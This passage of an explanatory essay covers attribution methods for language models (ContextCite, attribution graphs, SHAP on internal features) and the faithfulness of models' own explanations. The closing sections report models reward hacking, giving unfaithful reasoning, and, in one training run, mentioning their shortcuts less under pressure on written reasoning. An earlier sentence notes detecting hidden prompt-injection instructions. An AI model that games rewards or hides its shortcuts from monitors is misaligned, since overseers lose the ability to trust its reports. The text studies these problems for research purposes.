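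ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) ≈ *b* + *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + …

Here *s*ᵢ is 1 if sentence *i* is present and 0 if it isn't, and *w*ᵢ is that sentence's score. This is close to LIME with a very wide kernel. A penalty on the size of the weights pushes most of them to zero, which makes sense because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two small language models, with up to 1,000 examples from each of three tasks: questions about a Wikipedia article, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. They measured how far the statement's probability fell when they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences, and how well the scores predicted the effect of random deletions. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat all the alternatives,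 including gradients and deleting one sentence at a time. Average attention weights did almost as well on Llama-3-8B but poorly on Phi-3-mini, so a developer can't assume that attention will work on a new model.

The second measure favours ContextCite, because predicting random deletions is what the method learns to do. A linear model can also be wrong about sentences that repeat each other. Suppose two sentences state the same fact, and the probability of the statement is 0.9 if either is present and 0.1 if both are missing. Without the penalty, the fit gives these results:

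| Sentences kept | Probability | Converted value | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.9 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Either one | 0.9 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | −2.2 | −1.1 |

Deleting either sentence alone would make no difference to how likely the statement is, yet each scores 2.2, which suggests that deleting it would make the statement much less likely. The scores do correctly show that both sentences are involved, as Shapley values did for the two signs on the X-ray.

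ContextCite also shows how attribution, which finds the passage that caused a statement, differs from citation, which finds a passage that supports it. If a model misreads a sentence, nothing in the text supports its statement, but deletion can still find the misread sentence. Deletion can also find instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. In Cohen-Wang and colleagues' tests, ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95 percent of the time.

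They also expected that no sentence in the prompt would get credit if a model answered from knowledge it acquired in training. A later test did not support this. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) confirms that ContextCite was the best of the tested methods at predicting the effects of random deletions on two further datasets. But none of the methods could tell whether a model took content from the prompt or already knew it, and their ranking scores were all about 0.5, the level of guessing. One possible reason is that ContextCite measures the probability of the answer's exact wording. Deleting a sentence about the height of the Eiffel Tower could make that wording less likely even if the model would still give the right height.

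### From words to internal features

Attribution scores for words don't show what the model did with those words, so researchers also apply attribution to the model's internal features. They usually find these features with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that separate overlapping features. The calculation is the same, but its inputs are feature activations instead of words.

Anthropic's attribution graphs, published in 2025, trace a chain of features from the prompt to the answer. The researchers train substitutes for some of the model's layers, which reproduce those layers' outputs from features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they hold the attention weights fixed. One feature's effect on another is then simply

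activation of the first feature × weight between them

For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This intervention on the original model is much stronger evidence than the graph alone.

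The substitute layers reproduce the original ones imperfectly. Suppose a layer's true contribution to the answer is 10, and the substitute's features account for 4 and 3. The graph adds an error term of 3 to make the total right for this prompt, but nobody knows what that 3 consists of. The graph may also mispredict what would happen if a feature changed. Turning off the first feature lowers the substitute's output by 4, but the original model might lose only 1 if something in the unexplained part compensates. The graph also holds the attention weights fixed, so it can't explain why the model attended to particular words. According to *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights july 25*, researchers have replicated attribution graphs across several models, but the graphs explain only a minority of prompts.

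### Testing SHAP on 116 features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attributions for internal features of the language model GPT-2 Small with the measured effects of changing those features. They trained a linear probe to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the 32,768 features of an autoencoder. They then used SHAP to score each feature's contribution to the probe's output and averaged the scores over 2,000 reviews. Finally, they increased each of 116 features in turn and measured the change in GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

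| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP (linear probe) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| The linear probe's own weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| SHAP (small neural network as probe) | 0.279 | −0.157 |

SHAP was moderately good at finding features with large effects but gave almost no indication of whether a feature made the model more positive or more negative. For the linear probe, integrated gradients and gradient times input give exactly the same scores as SHAP. For the neural probe, the three methods correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 but only weakly with the measured effects, so their agreement was not evidence of accuracy.

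The result for direction is less damaging to SHAP than it looks. In a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is

weight × (average activation in the 2,000 reviews − average activation in 100 reference reviews)

Both sets of reviews came at random from the same collection, so the difference between their averages is largely chance. For example, a feature with a weight of 2 and averages of 0.50 and 0.52 gets a score of −0.04, even though it pushes the probe towards "positive". Scores for individual reviews avoid this problem. They correlated positively with direction, though the correlation was still only 0.144 among active features. Xie and Al-Moubayed also conclude that averaging destroys information about direction.

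The test also applies SHAP to a probe that classifies reviews, but measures the effects of interventions on what GPT-2 writes. Even SHAP scores that described the probe perfectly would match those effects only if GPT-2 used the features in the same way as the probe.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tested SHAP on sentences they had edited, so they knew what had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the affected features with a ranking score of 0.792. When they deleted the only emotional word in a sentence, the score was 0.520, close to guessing, although GPT-2's preference moved in the expected direction 77 percent of the time. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly. Zhou and colleagues found a similar weakness in image models, where saliency methods often detected a watermark better than its absence.

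### A model's account of itself

Another method is to ask a language model why it gave an answer. The reply is an extra output, like an X-ray network's age estimate, and need not depend on the information that produced the answer. Ordinary training favours replies that resemble human explanations, so they sound plausible whether or not they describe how the model reached its answer.

Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. The written steps are inputs to the answer, as in a concept bottleneck, but the model can still bypass them and use the question directly. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Conmy, 2025) describes a simple test for this. Asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, models sometimes answered "yes" both times, with a coherent argument for each. A general leaning towards "yes" may have determined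 both answers, but the arguments didn't mention it. The rate reached 13 percent in one of the production models tested but was only 0.04 percent in Claude Sonnet 3.7 with written reasoning. The test detects only contradictions, so it would miss a bias that produces consistent answers and never appears in the reasoning.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) train models to give better accounts of their own computations. They first use other interpretability methods to establish what a model's features encode, how its internal activations affect one another and how much particular input words influence its output. They then train the model to describe these results. After tens of thousands of examples, the model could also answer new questions of the same kinds. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different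 model trained to explain it, even if the other model was much more capable. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the explanations draw partly on the model's access to its own internal activations.

Measurements of the model are a better training target than the human explanations that Codella and colleagues used, but descriptions trained on them can still inherit the mistakes of the measurement methods. Descriptions of a word's influence on the output are the easiest to check, since a user can delete the word and see whether the output changes.

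Other researchers have trained models to mention when they reward hack, or get a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights july 25* reports that this reduced undetected reward hacking from 88 to 6 percent. That doesn't show that the models took fewer shortcuts, because the figure only covers hacking that went undetected.

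### Training on written reasoning

Training can also make a model's account less informative. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the example of a small run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The run did not contribute to any production model.

During training, open discussion of shortcuts in the model's reasoning, measured by the frequency of relevant terms, fell by 61 percent, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 percent. Someone who monitored only those terms would have thought that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent. If the signs in the solutions are a fair measure of the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and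 the number that the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46.

A model can respond to such pressure by giving up shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. Only the second response keeps whatever reward the shortcuts bring, so training can favour it even if nobody intends to teach concealment. In a comparable run without this pressure, the vocabulary stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the pressure caused the drop. However, this evidence comes from one small run, and even at its end the model mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts.

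Developers could keep a language model's written reasoning out of the training signal, just as they keep a probe's errors from changing the network. The separation is less complete than with a probe, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer. Training on the answer alone can therefore still change how the model describes its reasons.
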